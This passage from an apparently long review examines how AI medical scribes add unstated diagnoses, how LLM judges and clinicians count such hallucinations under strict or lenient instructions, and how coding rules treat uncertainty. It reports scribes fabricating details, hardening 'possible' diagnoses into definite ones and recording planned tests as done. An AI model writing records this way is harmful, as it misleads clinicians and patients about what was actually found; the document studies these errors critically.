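The second set was inference-aware. It told the judge to accept anything stated in the conversation, any paraphrase or medical equivalent, and any "medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw". Standard summary phrases could pass too, as could goals consistent with a treatment the doctor had described. The judge took each claim through five steps:

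1. State the claim.
2. Look for it, or an equivalent, among the facts relevant to all four parts of the note.
3. If it is there, accept it and stop.
4. If not, ask whether it is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a change of terminology. If so, accept it and stop.
5. Otherwise, call it a hallucination and give the reason.

For every claim, the system also retrieved related entries from a knowledge base and added them to this judge's input. The knowledge base drew on SNOMED CT (a standard vocabulary of clinical terms and their relationships), ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases), and lists of drug names. With these entries, the judge could confirm that Zestril and lisinopril are the same drug, or that a group of symptoms fits a recognised diagnosis. But neither SNOMED CT nor ICD-10 can show that a particular patient has the disease, or that the doctor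 thought so.

A claim always had to fail if it included a drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the source, named a test or procedure that nobody mentioned, gave a diagnosis that was neither stated nor inferable from the symptoms, or contradicted a stated fact.

The average hallucination rate was 35.2 percent with the literal judge and 9.1 percent with the inference-aware judge. Human annotators flagged 10.4 percent. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the literal judge's extra flags came from the evaluation's design, not from real errors in the notes.

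### How far the result goes

Part of that conclusion is secure. If the literal judge flagged 35.2 percent of the claims and the annotators flagged 10.4 percent of the same claims, then the annotators accepted at least 24.8 percent of all the claims even though the judge rejected them, however the flags overlap. A judge that flags everything the speakers did not explicitly say is therefore a poor guide to what human reviewers consider wrong.

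But many of the disputed claims were not diagnoses. In the stomach-pain case, the literal judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the word "emesis" was not in the transcript, and rejected lisinopril because the patient had called it Zestril. Few supporters of literal grounding would reject either, and Wu and colleagues' strict scoring guide allows faithful paraphrase. The drop from 35.2 to 9.1 percent therefore combines the effect of accepting paraphrase, which nearly everyone would do, with the effect of accepting inferred diagnoses, which people disagree about. Vachhani and colleagues don't report how many flags concerned inferred diagnoses. They also introduced the new prompt, the knowledge base and the search across all parts of the note at the same time, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

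The close match between 9.1 and 10.4 percent doesn't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. If the notes contained 1,000 claims, the judge would flag 91 and the annotators 104, and the two lists could have 91 claims in common or none. Even with none in common, the judge and the annotators would agree on 805 claims, because both accept most of them. To show that the judge can stand in for a clinician, the team would have to report how often both flagged the same claim, which it doesn't do. The team attributes the remaining difference to normal variation between annotators, but doesn't measure that variation or say how many annotators took part.

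Human reviewers may not provide a firm standard. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The word "reasonable" is a bigger problem, because the prompt doesn't specify how probable an inference has to be. A trained clinician can draw several inferences from burning stomach pain. A 30 percent chance of an ulcer is a reasonable ground for considering an ulcer, but not for recording that the patient has one. Because the five steps allow the hallucination label only as a last resort, borderline claims will tend to pass.

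The tiers also don't account for certainty, so "Likely PUD" and an unhedged "Peptic Ulcer Disease (NSAID induced)" both pass as tier 3 inferences. A system that graded certainty could accept the first and reject the second. This is probably the easiest flaw to fix, since it would only require one more check per claim, on whether the source justifies stating the diagnosis as confidently as it is written.

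Vachhani and colleagues say that the inference-aware judge is no more lenient towards real fabrications. Their comparison table illustrates this only with a family history of colorectal cancer and a sulfonamide allergy, which are easy to catch and do not appear in the printed note. The table omits additions in the note that are harder to catch, such as the patient's age and his 15 pack-years of smoking.

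The rule about unmentioned procedures is also less firm than it looks. The note suggests considering a gastroenterology referral and an endoscopy if the symptoms persist, though nobody mentioned either. The judge accepted the referral as standard care. An endoscopy would be just as standard, but it should fail under the written rule because it is a procedure. The table doesn't include a verdict on the endoscopy.

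Finally, a more lenient standard makes documentation software look better, and the researchers' employer sells such software. That is a reason to repeat the study independently, but not to dismiss the result. Fox and colleagues found in their own experiment that changing only a reviewer's instructions could change the error count severalfold. They argue that neither a strict nor a lenient standard is correct, and that an error rate is meaningful only alongside the instructions that produced it. That seems right for measurement, where researchers can report both rates. It doesn't help someone designing a scribe, because the draft has to either include the ulcer or leave it out.

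### Why "possible" matters to a coder

Professional rules help with the question of certainty. In the United States, coders translate the diagnoses in a visit note into codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10. CMS and NCHS, the federal agencies for health insurance programmes and health statistics, publish the coding guidelines, which US law requires coders to follow. The current edition took effect on October 1, 2026.

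For outpatient visits, the guidelines forbid coding a diagnosis described in the note as "probable", "suspected", "rule out", a "working diagnosis" or a similar term. The coder instead records whatever is certain at that visit, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. The stomach-pain note lists "peptic ulcer disease" without any such qualifier, so the coder records an ulcer. If the diagnosis were written as "possible peptic ulcer disease", the coder would record upper abdominal pain instead.

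Coders are not supposed to correct this by judging the evidence themselves. Under the guidelines, the provider's statement that the patient has a condition is sufficient, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. A coder who finds conflicting documentation should ask the provider. But a consistent note that states a diagnosis without hedging gives the coder little reason to ask, even if a model added the diagnosis and the doctor didn't notice the addition.

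This creates a problem for the inference-aware defence of the stomach-pain note. Vachhani and colleagues describe the ulcer and reflux as "working diagnoses", one of the terms the outpatient rule lists, so by their own description neither should be coded. The note omits those words, so both would be coded. Hardening is therefore an error in an outpatient note, even if a scribe may infer diagnoses.

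*AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), an HCC Buddy article for medical coders, uses sepsis as an example. A clinic note of "possible sepsis" does not support a sepsis code, but if an AI draft omits "possible" and the doctor signs it, the note appears to confirm a life-threatening illness. The article also describes a University of California, Irvine study in which clinicians who edited AI drafts added hedges more often than they removed them, which suggests that many clinicians see excess certainty as something to correct.

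Hospital inpatients come under the opposite rule. RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* quotes the guideline that if a diagnosis is still "probable" or "likely" at discharge, the hospital's coder treats it as established. This rule does not apply to the doctor's own bill. So dropping "probable" from a discharge summary may not change the hospital's code, though it could still mislead the next doctor. A test of scribes based only on inpatient codes would miss the error.

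The guidelines do let coders make some inferences. Where the classification joins two conditions with the word "with" or "in", coders presume a causal link even if the provider never stated one, unless the provider clearly documents that the conditions are unrelated or another guideline requires an explicit link. Because these pairings come from a published list, two coders with the same note should reach the same answer, which a standard like "a medically reasonable inference" does not ensure.

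### Marking the inference

Under labelled inference, the Assessment might contain this line: "Not stated in the consultation. Suggested: possible peptic ulcer disease. Confirm or delete." The doctor gets a useful reminder but still makes the diagnosis and is accountable for it. If the doctor confirms the suggestion as a suspicion, the record shows it as the doctor's own, at the right strength. Hedging alone can't achieve this. Labelling also keeps inference separate from verification, as Bahamonde wants.

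German doctors already label diagnoses for certainty. KBV's *Wegweiser ICD-10-GM* (2024), a coding guide from the national association of doctors who treat publicly insured patients, requires a letter with every outpatient diagnosis code:

- **V**: suspected, meaning that the doctor can neither confirm the diagnosis nor rule it out
- **G**: confirmed
- **A**: ruled out
- **Z**: a past condition that no longer needs treatment of its own but still led to some care

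Doctors may have to update the letter when they carry a diagnosis into the next quarter. The treating doctor remains responsible for the code even if someone else enters it. The system shows that doctors can routinely record uncertainty in a required field, rather than in wording that a summary might drop. But a "V" shows only that a diagnosis is suspected, not whether the doctor or a model suspected it.

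Another kind of label records that AI was involved. *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a trial standard from HL7 International, which publishes a widely used format for exchanging health records. It requires the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", on any record item that AI produced or changed. Software can attach the code to a whole item or to one part of it, such as a single diagnosis. The code does not indicate how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. A separate, optional provenance record can hold those details, including the name of the person who checked the output.

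The AIAST label is too broad for an AI scribe. Because the software drafts the entire note, the label would apply both to the penicillin allergy that the patient reported and to the ulcer that nobody mentioned. Labelling inferences requires a narrower label that means "nobody said this". To apply it correctly, the model or other software has to recognise which diagnoses in the note are inferred. That is easier than deciding which are justified, but it still requires comparing meanings, not just words.

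Regulation may also discourage makers from adding such a mark. In one of its examples, the MHRA counts a scribe with an optional "generated insights" feature that suggests diagnoses as a medical device, even if a warning says it does not replace traditional diagnosis. The TGA takes the same view. Because a scribe's status depends on what its maker intends it to do, a company that labels its model's inferences may face more regulation than one that leaves them unlabelled. Both regulators still expect makers to reduce foreseeable risks through design.

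In Australia, software that only supports a clinician's decision does not have to be on the register of approved devices if it shows how it generated the recommendation and does not analyse information from another medical device. A scribe that listed the ibuprofen and the pattern of pain beside "possible ulcer" might qualify for this exemption.

Labelled inference looks like the best of the three positions for diagnoses, because it keeps the useful suggestion and shows where it came from. Its weakness is that it relies on a doctor to confirm the suggestions. A hurried doctor who accepts every suggestion with one click turns the model's guesses into signed diagnoses, which will look more trustworthy than they did before.

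### When a translation implies an examination

Psychiatry is a hard case for all three positions, because much of a psychiatric examination is conversation, and small changes of wording can alter what the examination appears to have covered. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had just used an AI scribe for the first time, in consultations with actors playing the patients (*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, 2026).

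One psychiatrist asked, "could you hear any voices", and in the note the answer became "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist called this a "very good interpretation", since doctors prefer to ask in plain words and record the answer in professional terms.

Bokhari and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the entry may imply that the psychiatrist explicitly assessed the patient for hallucinations when the psychiatrist did not ask in that form, or perhaps at all. The technical term is also broader than the question, since auditory hallucinations include music and other sounds as well as voices. A patient may answer only about that moment, or may believe the voices are real people nearby. A later reader could easily assume that the psychiatrist had explored all this and found nothing.

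In the stomach-pain note, the doctor asked about difficulty swallowing, which is what "dysphagia" means, so "denies dysphagia" only translates the question into a medical term. "Denied auditory hallucinations" looks like the same kind of translation, and under Vachhani and colleagues' scheme it would probably count as a paraphrase. The judge would then accept it at the third step, before considering whether it was an inference. A literal rule that allows faithful paraphrase might accept it too, and a system that labels only inferred diagnoses would leave it unmarked. A safer entry would keep the question: "Asked whether the patient could hear voices; patient said no."

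Another psychiatrist's scribe recorded a patient's affect as "euphoric" when it was not. Affect is the emotion a patient shows, and clinicians judge it partly from facial expression and movement, which a microphone can't pick up. The scribe presented an inference as an observation. The note named no disease, but euphoria is a classic sign of mania, so a later reader might infer that diagnosis.

The same scribe also marked parts of the standard assessment "not done" when the psychiatrist had not covered them. One psychiatrist said that a reminder about an unasked forensic history could be useful in real practice. Supporters of literal grounding could cite this as evidence that a literal note can show what is missing. A doctor who sees "diagnosis not stated" in a draft can add the diagnosis before signing.

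## How often does it happen, and how much depends on who counts?

The main studies of errors in AI-written clinical text report rates for hallucinations of every kind, ranging from 1.47 percent to 64 percent, but no separate rate for unsupported diagnoses. Much of that gap arises because the low figure is a share of sentences and the high one is a share of whole documents. The researchers also defined hallucination differently and used different reviewers. Several published examples or breakdowns that give some idea of how many of the errors were diagnoses.

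### Counting sentences

The 1.47 percent comes from the GPT-4 experiments by Asgari and colleagues, who worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes note-writing software. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations in each, and recruited 50 doctors to check the 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if they found no evidence for it. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers marked 191 of 12,999 sentences as hallucinations, and classed 84 of these (44 percent) as major because they could change diagnosis or treatment.

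The same errors look much rarer when counted per sentence than per note. These notes averaged 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47 percent of sentences is about 42 hallucinations per 100 notes, 19 of them major. The 1.47 percent is also an average over very different experiments. In one, GPT-4 listed facts before writing the note. That experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and the team judged the method too error-prone to pursue. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and the total seems to reach 450 notes only if those are included.

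Asgari and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into 82 fabrications, 56 negations (where the note denies something relevant), 33 mix-ups of context and 20 errors of causality. None of these categories corresponds to diagnoses, and examples in the preprint's supplement show that the team filed unstated diagnoses under more than one of them.

One note gave the clinical impression as "Possible upper respiratory tract infection or COPD exacerbation" (a COPD exacerbation is a flare-up of chronic lung disease) and cited the patient's smoking. The reviewer called this a major error of causality because nobody in the transcript had made the connection. Another note gave the impression as a chronic cough "possibly exacerbated by smoking, with a history of asthma". The supplement lists that sentence both as a minor fabrication, with the comment "not explicitly mentioned but accurate", and as a minor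 error of causality.

In these examples, the reviewing doctors used a literal standard to decide what was a hallucination and their medical judgement to decide how serious it was. They counted both impressions as hallucinations even though each contained a hedge. They were more lenient when a note left out a diagnosis that had been stated. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that "you may have an upper respiratory tract infection", and the reviewer classed leaving this out of the note as a minor omission.

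The location of the errors gives a rough idea of how often models add unsupported diagnoses. Asgari and colleagues put major hallucinations in the Plan at 21 percent, in the Assessment at 10.5 percent and in the symptoms section at 5.2 percent. These percentages match whole numbers of sentences only if they are shares of all 191 hallucinations, which gives about 40, 20 and 10. Twenty major hallucinations in the Assessment across 450 notes is between four and five per 100 notes. Some of the 20 were probably not diagnoses, and a model can also add a diagnosis under past medical history, so the true rate could be lower or higher.

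### Asking the doctor who was there

An annotator with a transcript can't know what the doctor was thinking. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report a two-month pilot in 2024 in which physicians at the University of California, Davis, instead rated drafts of their own consultations, usually on the same day. The 31 volunteers used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported hallucinations in 41 of the rated notes (11.5 percent) and accidental omissions in 64 (18 percent). In nine notes, they thought a hallucination could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

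The survey defined a hallucination as "inaccurate, undiscussed, hallucinated information that was made up by the AI". Because the definition includes "inaccurate", a doctor who had privately concluded that the man with stomach pain had an ulcer would have had no reason to report "peptic ulcer disease" in the draft. An annotator applying the literal standard would have marked it. The 11.5 percent is therefore closer to a rate of additions that the doctor believed to be false.

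Some of the errors were diagnoses. Physicians reported that the scribe had recorded a history of osteoporosis "without supporting evidence", which they rated 3 out of 5 for potential harm, and had falsely stated that a patient had diabetes, which they rated 4. Taylor and colleagues give these as examples of severity, but they don't say how many of the 41 hallucinations were diagnoses or whether these two were hallucinations. The scribe could have picked up a remark about someone else.

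The true figure could well be higher than 11.5 percent. All 41 hallucinations had a harm score of at least 1, so the count seems to leave out any that the physician thought harmless. One example with a score of 0 was advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave. The physicians typically spent 38 seconds entering each assessment, and nobody compared their answers with a recording.

### Summaries of existing records

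A study of discharge summaries comes closest to counting invented diagnoses directly. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the emergency doctor's note from each of 100 visits and told it to add nothing. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary against the note and found hallucinations, defined as fabricated information that was not in the note, in 42 of the 100 summaries. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, produced hallucinations in 64 summaries of the same notes.

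The team then sorted GPT-4's hallucinations by content, and the categories add up to 48. One was an invented diagnosis, and one was an invented cause, in a summary that attributed a headache to changes after surgery. GPT-4 far more often invented follow-up appointments with specialists (11) and advice on when to return to hospital (7). Another 15 occurred when GPT-4 filled in gaps where the hospital had removed parts of the notes to protect patients' privacy.

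At least one of those gaps was a missing diagnosis, and GPT-4's guess at it was its most dangerous hallucination. It wrote that a patient had vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the real diagnosis was migraine. The reviewing physician scored the potential for harm at 6 out of 7.

That makes at least three invented diagnoses or causes in 100 summaries, although a hospital using complete notes would not have had the third. An AI scribe might do worse because it works from a transcript, which may contain no conclusion. An emergency doctor's note usually contains the doctor's conclusion, so GPT-4 seldom had to supply one. Newer models may invent fewer diagnoses or causes than this version of GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

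Some hospitals now use tools built into the record system to summarise a patient's whole chart. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who evaluated one such tool, Epic's IP Insights, across seven hospitals. They split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content, and an automated detector flagged 11.79 percent of the units as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

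Yesil Science overstates the evidence by calling the flagged units fabricated. After developing the detector, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of physicians on only five summaries, containing 295 units, and the verdicts differed on nine. If all nine were false alarms and the same rate held elsewhere, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong. The article does not break the flags down by type, so it gives no figure for diagnoses.

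In the same preprint, researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9 percent of the pairs had the same meaning. This affects how to read every count in this area, because an unsupported diagnosis could easily appear in one version and be missing from the next. A study that checks one draft per patient can't detect this variation.

### A census of three commercial scribes

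The most detailed and most recent count comes from Fox and colleagues, who put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. The consultations were 57 mock appointments in UK primary care, 45 simulated US visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. One product produced two versions of each note, bringing the total to 565. None of the products had access to a patient record. The team sells evaluation tools but had no product of its own in the comparison.

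A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches were each for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a plan recorded as done, and the twelfth was for any other error. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors, and the model rated 5,898 of these as important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and a second model, GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each candidate, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This panel upheld 618 candidates, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3 percent).

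The 618 findings cover roughly 265 distinct errors, because different searches often found the same one. Many of the findings were invented names, sexes or dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right. Without those, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8 percent.

The researchers used software to group similar findings and obtained 17 clusters. The largest concerned allergies and medication lists. No cluster consisted of invented diagnoses, but one consisted of 53 findings in which the note left out a working diagnosis that the clinician had stated, as happened with the gastroenteritis patient. All 53 came from the same product, so the format of that product's notes probably caused the omissions.

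The errors closest to over-inference were these:

- **Planned tests recorded as done (32 findings).** In one consultation, the clinician still had to arrange an electrocardiogram with reception, and the note recorded it as performed.
- **Options recorded as prescriptions (14 findings).** A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions.
- **Telephone histories written up as examinations (42 findings, from 10 consultations).** One clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash.

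The tests and prescriptions are cases of hardening, and the severity review graded 44 of those 46 findings critical. The telephone examinations turn a patient's description into a clinician's observation. They contain no diagnosis, but a later reader would give the observation more weight than the description as evidence for one.

The scribes may have invented diagnoses even though no cluster formed for them. The software needed at least ten similar findings to form a cluster, and it left 55 findings unclustered. Some unsupported diagnoses may also be in clusters with other names. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording did not capture the patient's answer to a question about allergies, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. The census counts this as an allergy error, but it is arguably also an unsupported diagnosis, and a dangerous one, because aspirin is a standard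 treatment for a suspected heart attack.

### The same candidates under different instructions

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the result depended on their review instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review 1,295 candidate errors from a sample of 115 notes, with the same transcripts, notes and settings but a different instruction.

The original, strict instruction told the reviewer to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. The new, lenient one asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". Because the team had kept each model's separate verdicts from the original review, it could compare four results:

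| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The new instruction increased the number of errors more than eightfold with the same model and evidence. Replacing one strict reviewer with the other also doubled the share of notes with an error. Adding the second model and the tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 made little difference to the total.

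In the census, a strict reviewer needs strong grounds to accept that the note is wrong, so strictness favours the scribe. In the comparison by Vachhani and colleagues, the literal judge was harsher on the note, and the hallucination rate fell from 35.2 percent with that judge to 9.1 percent with the inference-aware one. The census's strict instruction is closer to the inference-aware judge, because both excuse reasonable inferences.

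Neither 9.3 nor 79.0 percent is the true share of candidates that were errors. The lenient total includes many minor organizational problems, such as text under the wrong heading, which would rarely harm a patient. The lenient reviewer upheld 88.5 percent of the sampled complaints about such text, while the strict panel upheld 4.3 percent. The two overall figures depend on how strict the reviewers were, and they are shares of what the searches had already flagged, so they don't measure how often scribes make mistakes.

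### Why a strict review hides over-inference

The strict instruction listed "justified clinical inference" among the things that were not errors. A reviewer following it would probably excuse the ulcer in the stomach-pain note, because the burning pain and daily ibuprofen could justify the inference and any remaining doubt counts in the note's favour. An invented dose is harder to excuse, because the reviewer can check whether the number is in the transcript.

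The panel's results follow this pattern. It upheld 32.2 percent of candidates about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6 percent of those about fabricated content. For hardening, which the study describes as plans or possibilities written as done or definite, it upheld only 4.5 percent. Before the panel's review there were more hardening candidates than fabrications, 552 against 395. Afterwards there were 25 against 97. (The two hardening clusters contain 46 findings because other searches found errors of this kind too.)

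Under the lenient instruction, the reviewer upheld at least 63.0 percent of the sampled candidates in every category large enough to compare. If that rate held for all 552 hardening candidates, about 350 would count as errors instead of 25. This projection is rough, but it shows how much the frequency of hardening depends on the reviewer's instructions.

A physician on the team and an independent clinician reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had rated as highly important but rejected. Neither knew the panel's verdicts, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. One came from a consultation in which the clinician had mentioned a warning sign of meningitis, a rash that does not fade under pressure. The note recorded the patient as having such a rash, although the patient's rash did fade. Nobody had diagnosed meningitis, but someone reading the note might well suspect it.

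The two doctors agreed with 45 of the 46 flags they saw, including 32 of the 33 that the panel had upheld and all 13 that it had not. Thirteen cases are not many, and the doctors may have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged, but their verdicts suggest that an ordinary clinical reader would object to more than the strict panel did.

Some unsupported diagnoses might also never have reached the panel. None of the eleven targeted searches looked specifically for unstated diagnoses, so they could only be found as fabrications, as hardening or in the open search. The searching model then discarded 7,780 candidates as unimportant, and nobody checked those. Omitted diagnoses are easier to confirm, because the reviewer only has to check whether a diagnosis stated in the transcript appears in the note. Finding 53 omitted diagnoses and no cluster of invented ones is therefore weak evidence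 that scribes omit diagnoses more often than they add them.

### Would more doctors settle it?

Using human reviewers does not remove the problem. The agreement of only 0.24 among ten clinicians, which Fox and colleagues cite from Bergman and colleagues, is a score on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

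If the clinicians called about half of the flags genuine, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and a score of 0.24 would mean that two clinicians agreed on about 62 percent of the flags. With so little agreement, a different group of clinicians could produce quite a different error rate from the same notes. The score covers documentation errors in general. Agreement on inferred diagnoses could be even lower, since they depend so heavily on judgement, but none of these studies measured it.

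Clinicians can also find far fewer errors than software does. In a second study by Bergman and colleagues, all affiliated with the company whose scribe they tested, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the AI notes. Clinicians who reviewed the same notes without its help found errors in 6.2 percent. The clinicians may have missed real errors, or the software may have flagged things that clinicians consider acceptable. If the clinicians did miss errors, the physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues, who also worked without help, may have missed some too.

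### How human-written notes compare

Doctors' notes also contain statements that reviewers class as hallucinations. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, report hallucinations in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physician-written ones. They had ties to the company whose scribe they evaluated, and they measured hallucination with a single yes-or-no question.

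The 20 percent figure may overstate how many of the physicians' notes were wrong, because doctors know things about their patients that nobody says during the visit. Hegselmann and colleagues found the same kind of addition in discharge instructions. A reviewer who looks only for support in the conversation would treat the word "ulcer" the same way whether it recorded a doctor's actual conclusion or a model's guess.

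One experiment by Asgari and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty. They asked clinicians to write notes from the consultation transcripts, so the clinicians had the same source as GPT-4 and no private knowledge of the patient. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's and fewer omissions. This suggests that people also add unsupported information when writing from a transcript, although the comparison was small and did not examine diagnoses separately.

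The same team compares its best results with an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, who found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. That comparison is much weaker because different reviewers counted different things, and the census shows that changing the instructions alone can change a total severalfold.

Two other comparisons favour human writers. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot with 100 hospital admissions, in which senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in AI-drafted summaries than in physician-written ones. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI notes scored lower for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, though a note can score badly on all three without containing an unsupported diagnosis.

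Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, so we can't tell from their 31.3 percent whether the scribes did better or worse than doctors would have. None of the human baselines includes a separate count of unsupported diagnoses. These studies don't establish that models add more of them than doctors do, though it is quite possible.

### What rate do the counts suggest for diagnoses?

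Reviewers seem to have found unsupported diagnoses in a few of every 100 documents written by the 2023 version of GPT-4. Williams and colleagues found at least three invented diagnoses or causes in 100 summaries, counting one that filled a gap where text had been removed for privacy. Asgari and colleagues found between four and five major hallucinations per 100 notes in the Assessment section, some of them diagnoses. The similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence, because the tasks and definitions differed.

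In ratings collected by Taylor and colleagues, physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5 percent of one scribe's notes in 2024. That figure is an approximate upper limit on the share of notes with a hallucinated diagnosis, and the real share was surely lower because the hallucinations included other kinds of content. But the limit applies only to diagnoses that the physician noticed, believed to be false and thought potentially harmful. It does not cover a correct guess, or a suspicion that the scribe recorded as a firm diagnosis and the physician was content to sign.

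There is no comparable estimate for current scribes. The census tested recent products, but its results could mean that invented diagnoses are rare or that the panel excused most of them. Fox and colleagues have released all 618 findings, so anyone could count the diagnoses among them. The 5,280 candidates that the panel rejected would probably be more informative, because they are more likely to include plausible but unsupported diagnoses.

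Even a complete count would depend on how the reviewer defines "unsupported". The stomach-pain note alone could add two diagnoses to the total, or none if the reviewer accepts reasonable inferences.

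## What happens once an unstated diagnosis is in the record?

Suppose the draft of the stomach-pain note lists "peptic ulcer disease" in the Assessment. Before signing, the doctor can delete the entry, soften it to "possible ulcer", or leave it unchanged. Once the doctor signs, other clinicians, billing staff and software use the note.

### What clinicians change before signing

The University of California's health system began piloting two commercial AI scribes in its outpatient clinics in late 2023. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the versions clinicians signed, to see whether clinicians tend to add or remove hedges.

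Their software paired each draft sentence with the most similar sentence in the signed note. It treated near-identical pairs as unchanged and looser matches as rewritten, and it picked out the words that differed. It counted sentences without a close match as deleted or inserted. The team then searched the rewritten text for 536 terms from earlier research on hedging. Three reviewers had labelled 386 of these as making a statement less certain, 46 as making it more certain and the rest as neutral.

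Clinicians added 10,381 hedging terms to the text they rewrote and removed 6,990. The rewritten text had a hedging term only after the edit in 4,803 sections, compared with 3,135 where it had one only before. The team scored 3,440 sections as less certain after editing and 2,516 as more certain. The tendency was the same for both vendors' drafts, though endocrinologists and urologists on average made the text more certain.

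These numbers are weaker evidence of overconfident drafts than they seem, because the rewritten passages also got longer. They averaged 3.8 words per section before editing and 5.45 after, an increase of 43 percent, while hedging terms increased by 49 percent. The rate of hedging terms therefore rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per hundred words. Clinicians who add detail will add some of these terms too, especially since the list includes "or" and "if". Direct substitutions are stronger evidence, but the most common, "likely" to "possibly", occurred only 71 times.

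Clinicians also have reasons to hedge that are unrelated to the draft. Zhou and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection.

The bigger gap is that the study can't show what share of unsupported diagnoses clinicians catch. The researchers compared drafts with signed notes, not with transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether a draft had gone beyond the consultation. If the doctor signs "peptic ulcer disease" unchanged, the comparison shows no edit, whether the doctor agreed with the diagnosis or overlooked it. If the doctor deletes the line, the main analysis excludes it, along with 216,199 other deleted sentences. The researchers also didn't report results for the Assessment section separately.

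Patients sometimes catch these errors themselves. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a patient who worked in healthcare and recognised a wrong diagnosis in an AI-written summary. Staff eventually corrected it and told the patient it was a typo.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes other cases that Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", which left the patient with a diagnosis of demyelination. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A later reader would probably assume that the patient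 had depression, even though the note named no new disease.

The 44 stories Healthwatch England received came from people who chose to respond, so they don't show how common such errors are. The organisation says it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians. It also commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90 percent were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably had no scribe, but patients who don't know that software drafted their notes have less reason to check them.

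### Whether later models repeat it

The next reader of the ulcer entry may be another language model, summarising the chart. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Jinghui Liu, Anthony Nguyen and Taylan Gurgenci tested how such a model handles a *diagnostic overcall*, an unconfirmed possible diagnosis that an AI system documents and a clinician would have left out. In their example, a clinician mentions cancer recurrence only because the patient has asked about it many times, and writes that it is unlikely. A model may take this to mean that the team is actively considering a recurrence.

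The researchers used the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a critical care database that predates AI-written notes. For each admission, they did the following:

1. They chose a condition that did not appear in the patient's notes or diagnosis codes. "Related" conditions often accompany the patient's main diagnosis, and "unrelated" ones rarely do.
2. A language model reworded one passage from a doctor's or nurse's note without changing its content. The chart with this passage was the control.
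3. The same model added the condition to the reworded passage as a possibility that the team had neither confirmed nor ruled out. This produced the altered chart.
4. A second model, the reader, wrote the hospital-course section of a discharge summary from each chart.
5. An LLM judge labelled the condition in each summary as confirmed, possible or absent. For the first two labels, it had to quote the words that named the condition.

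Both charts contained a passage that a model had reworded, so the style of AI writing can't account for a difference between the summaries. The propagation rate, π, is the share of admissions in which the condition appears in the summary of the altered chart but not in the summary of the control:

π = (1/N) × Σ m(altered) × [1 − m(control)]

N is the number of admissions tested with that type of condition, and Σ adds up the results for all of them. The value of m is 1 if the summary mentions the condition as confirmed or possible, and 0 if it doesn't. If both summaries mention it, the bracket is 0 and the admission adds nothing to the total, because the reader might have written the diagnosis anyway. If 30 of 100 altered charts lead to a mention, and in five of those cases the control does too, the rate is 25 percent.

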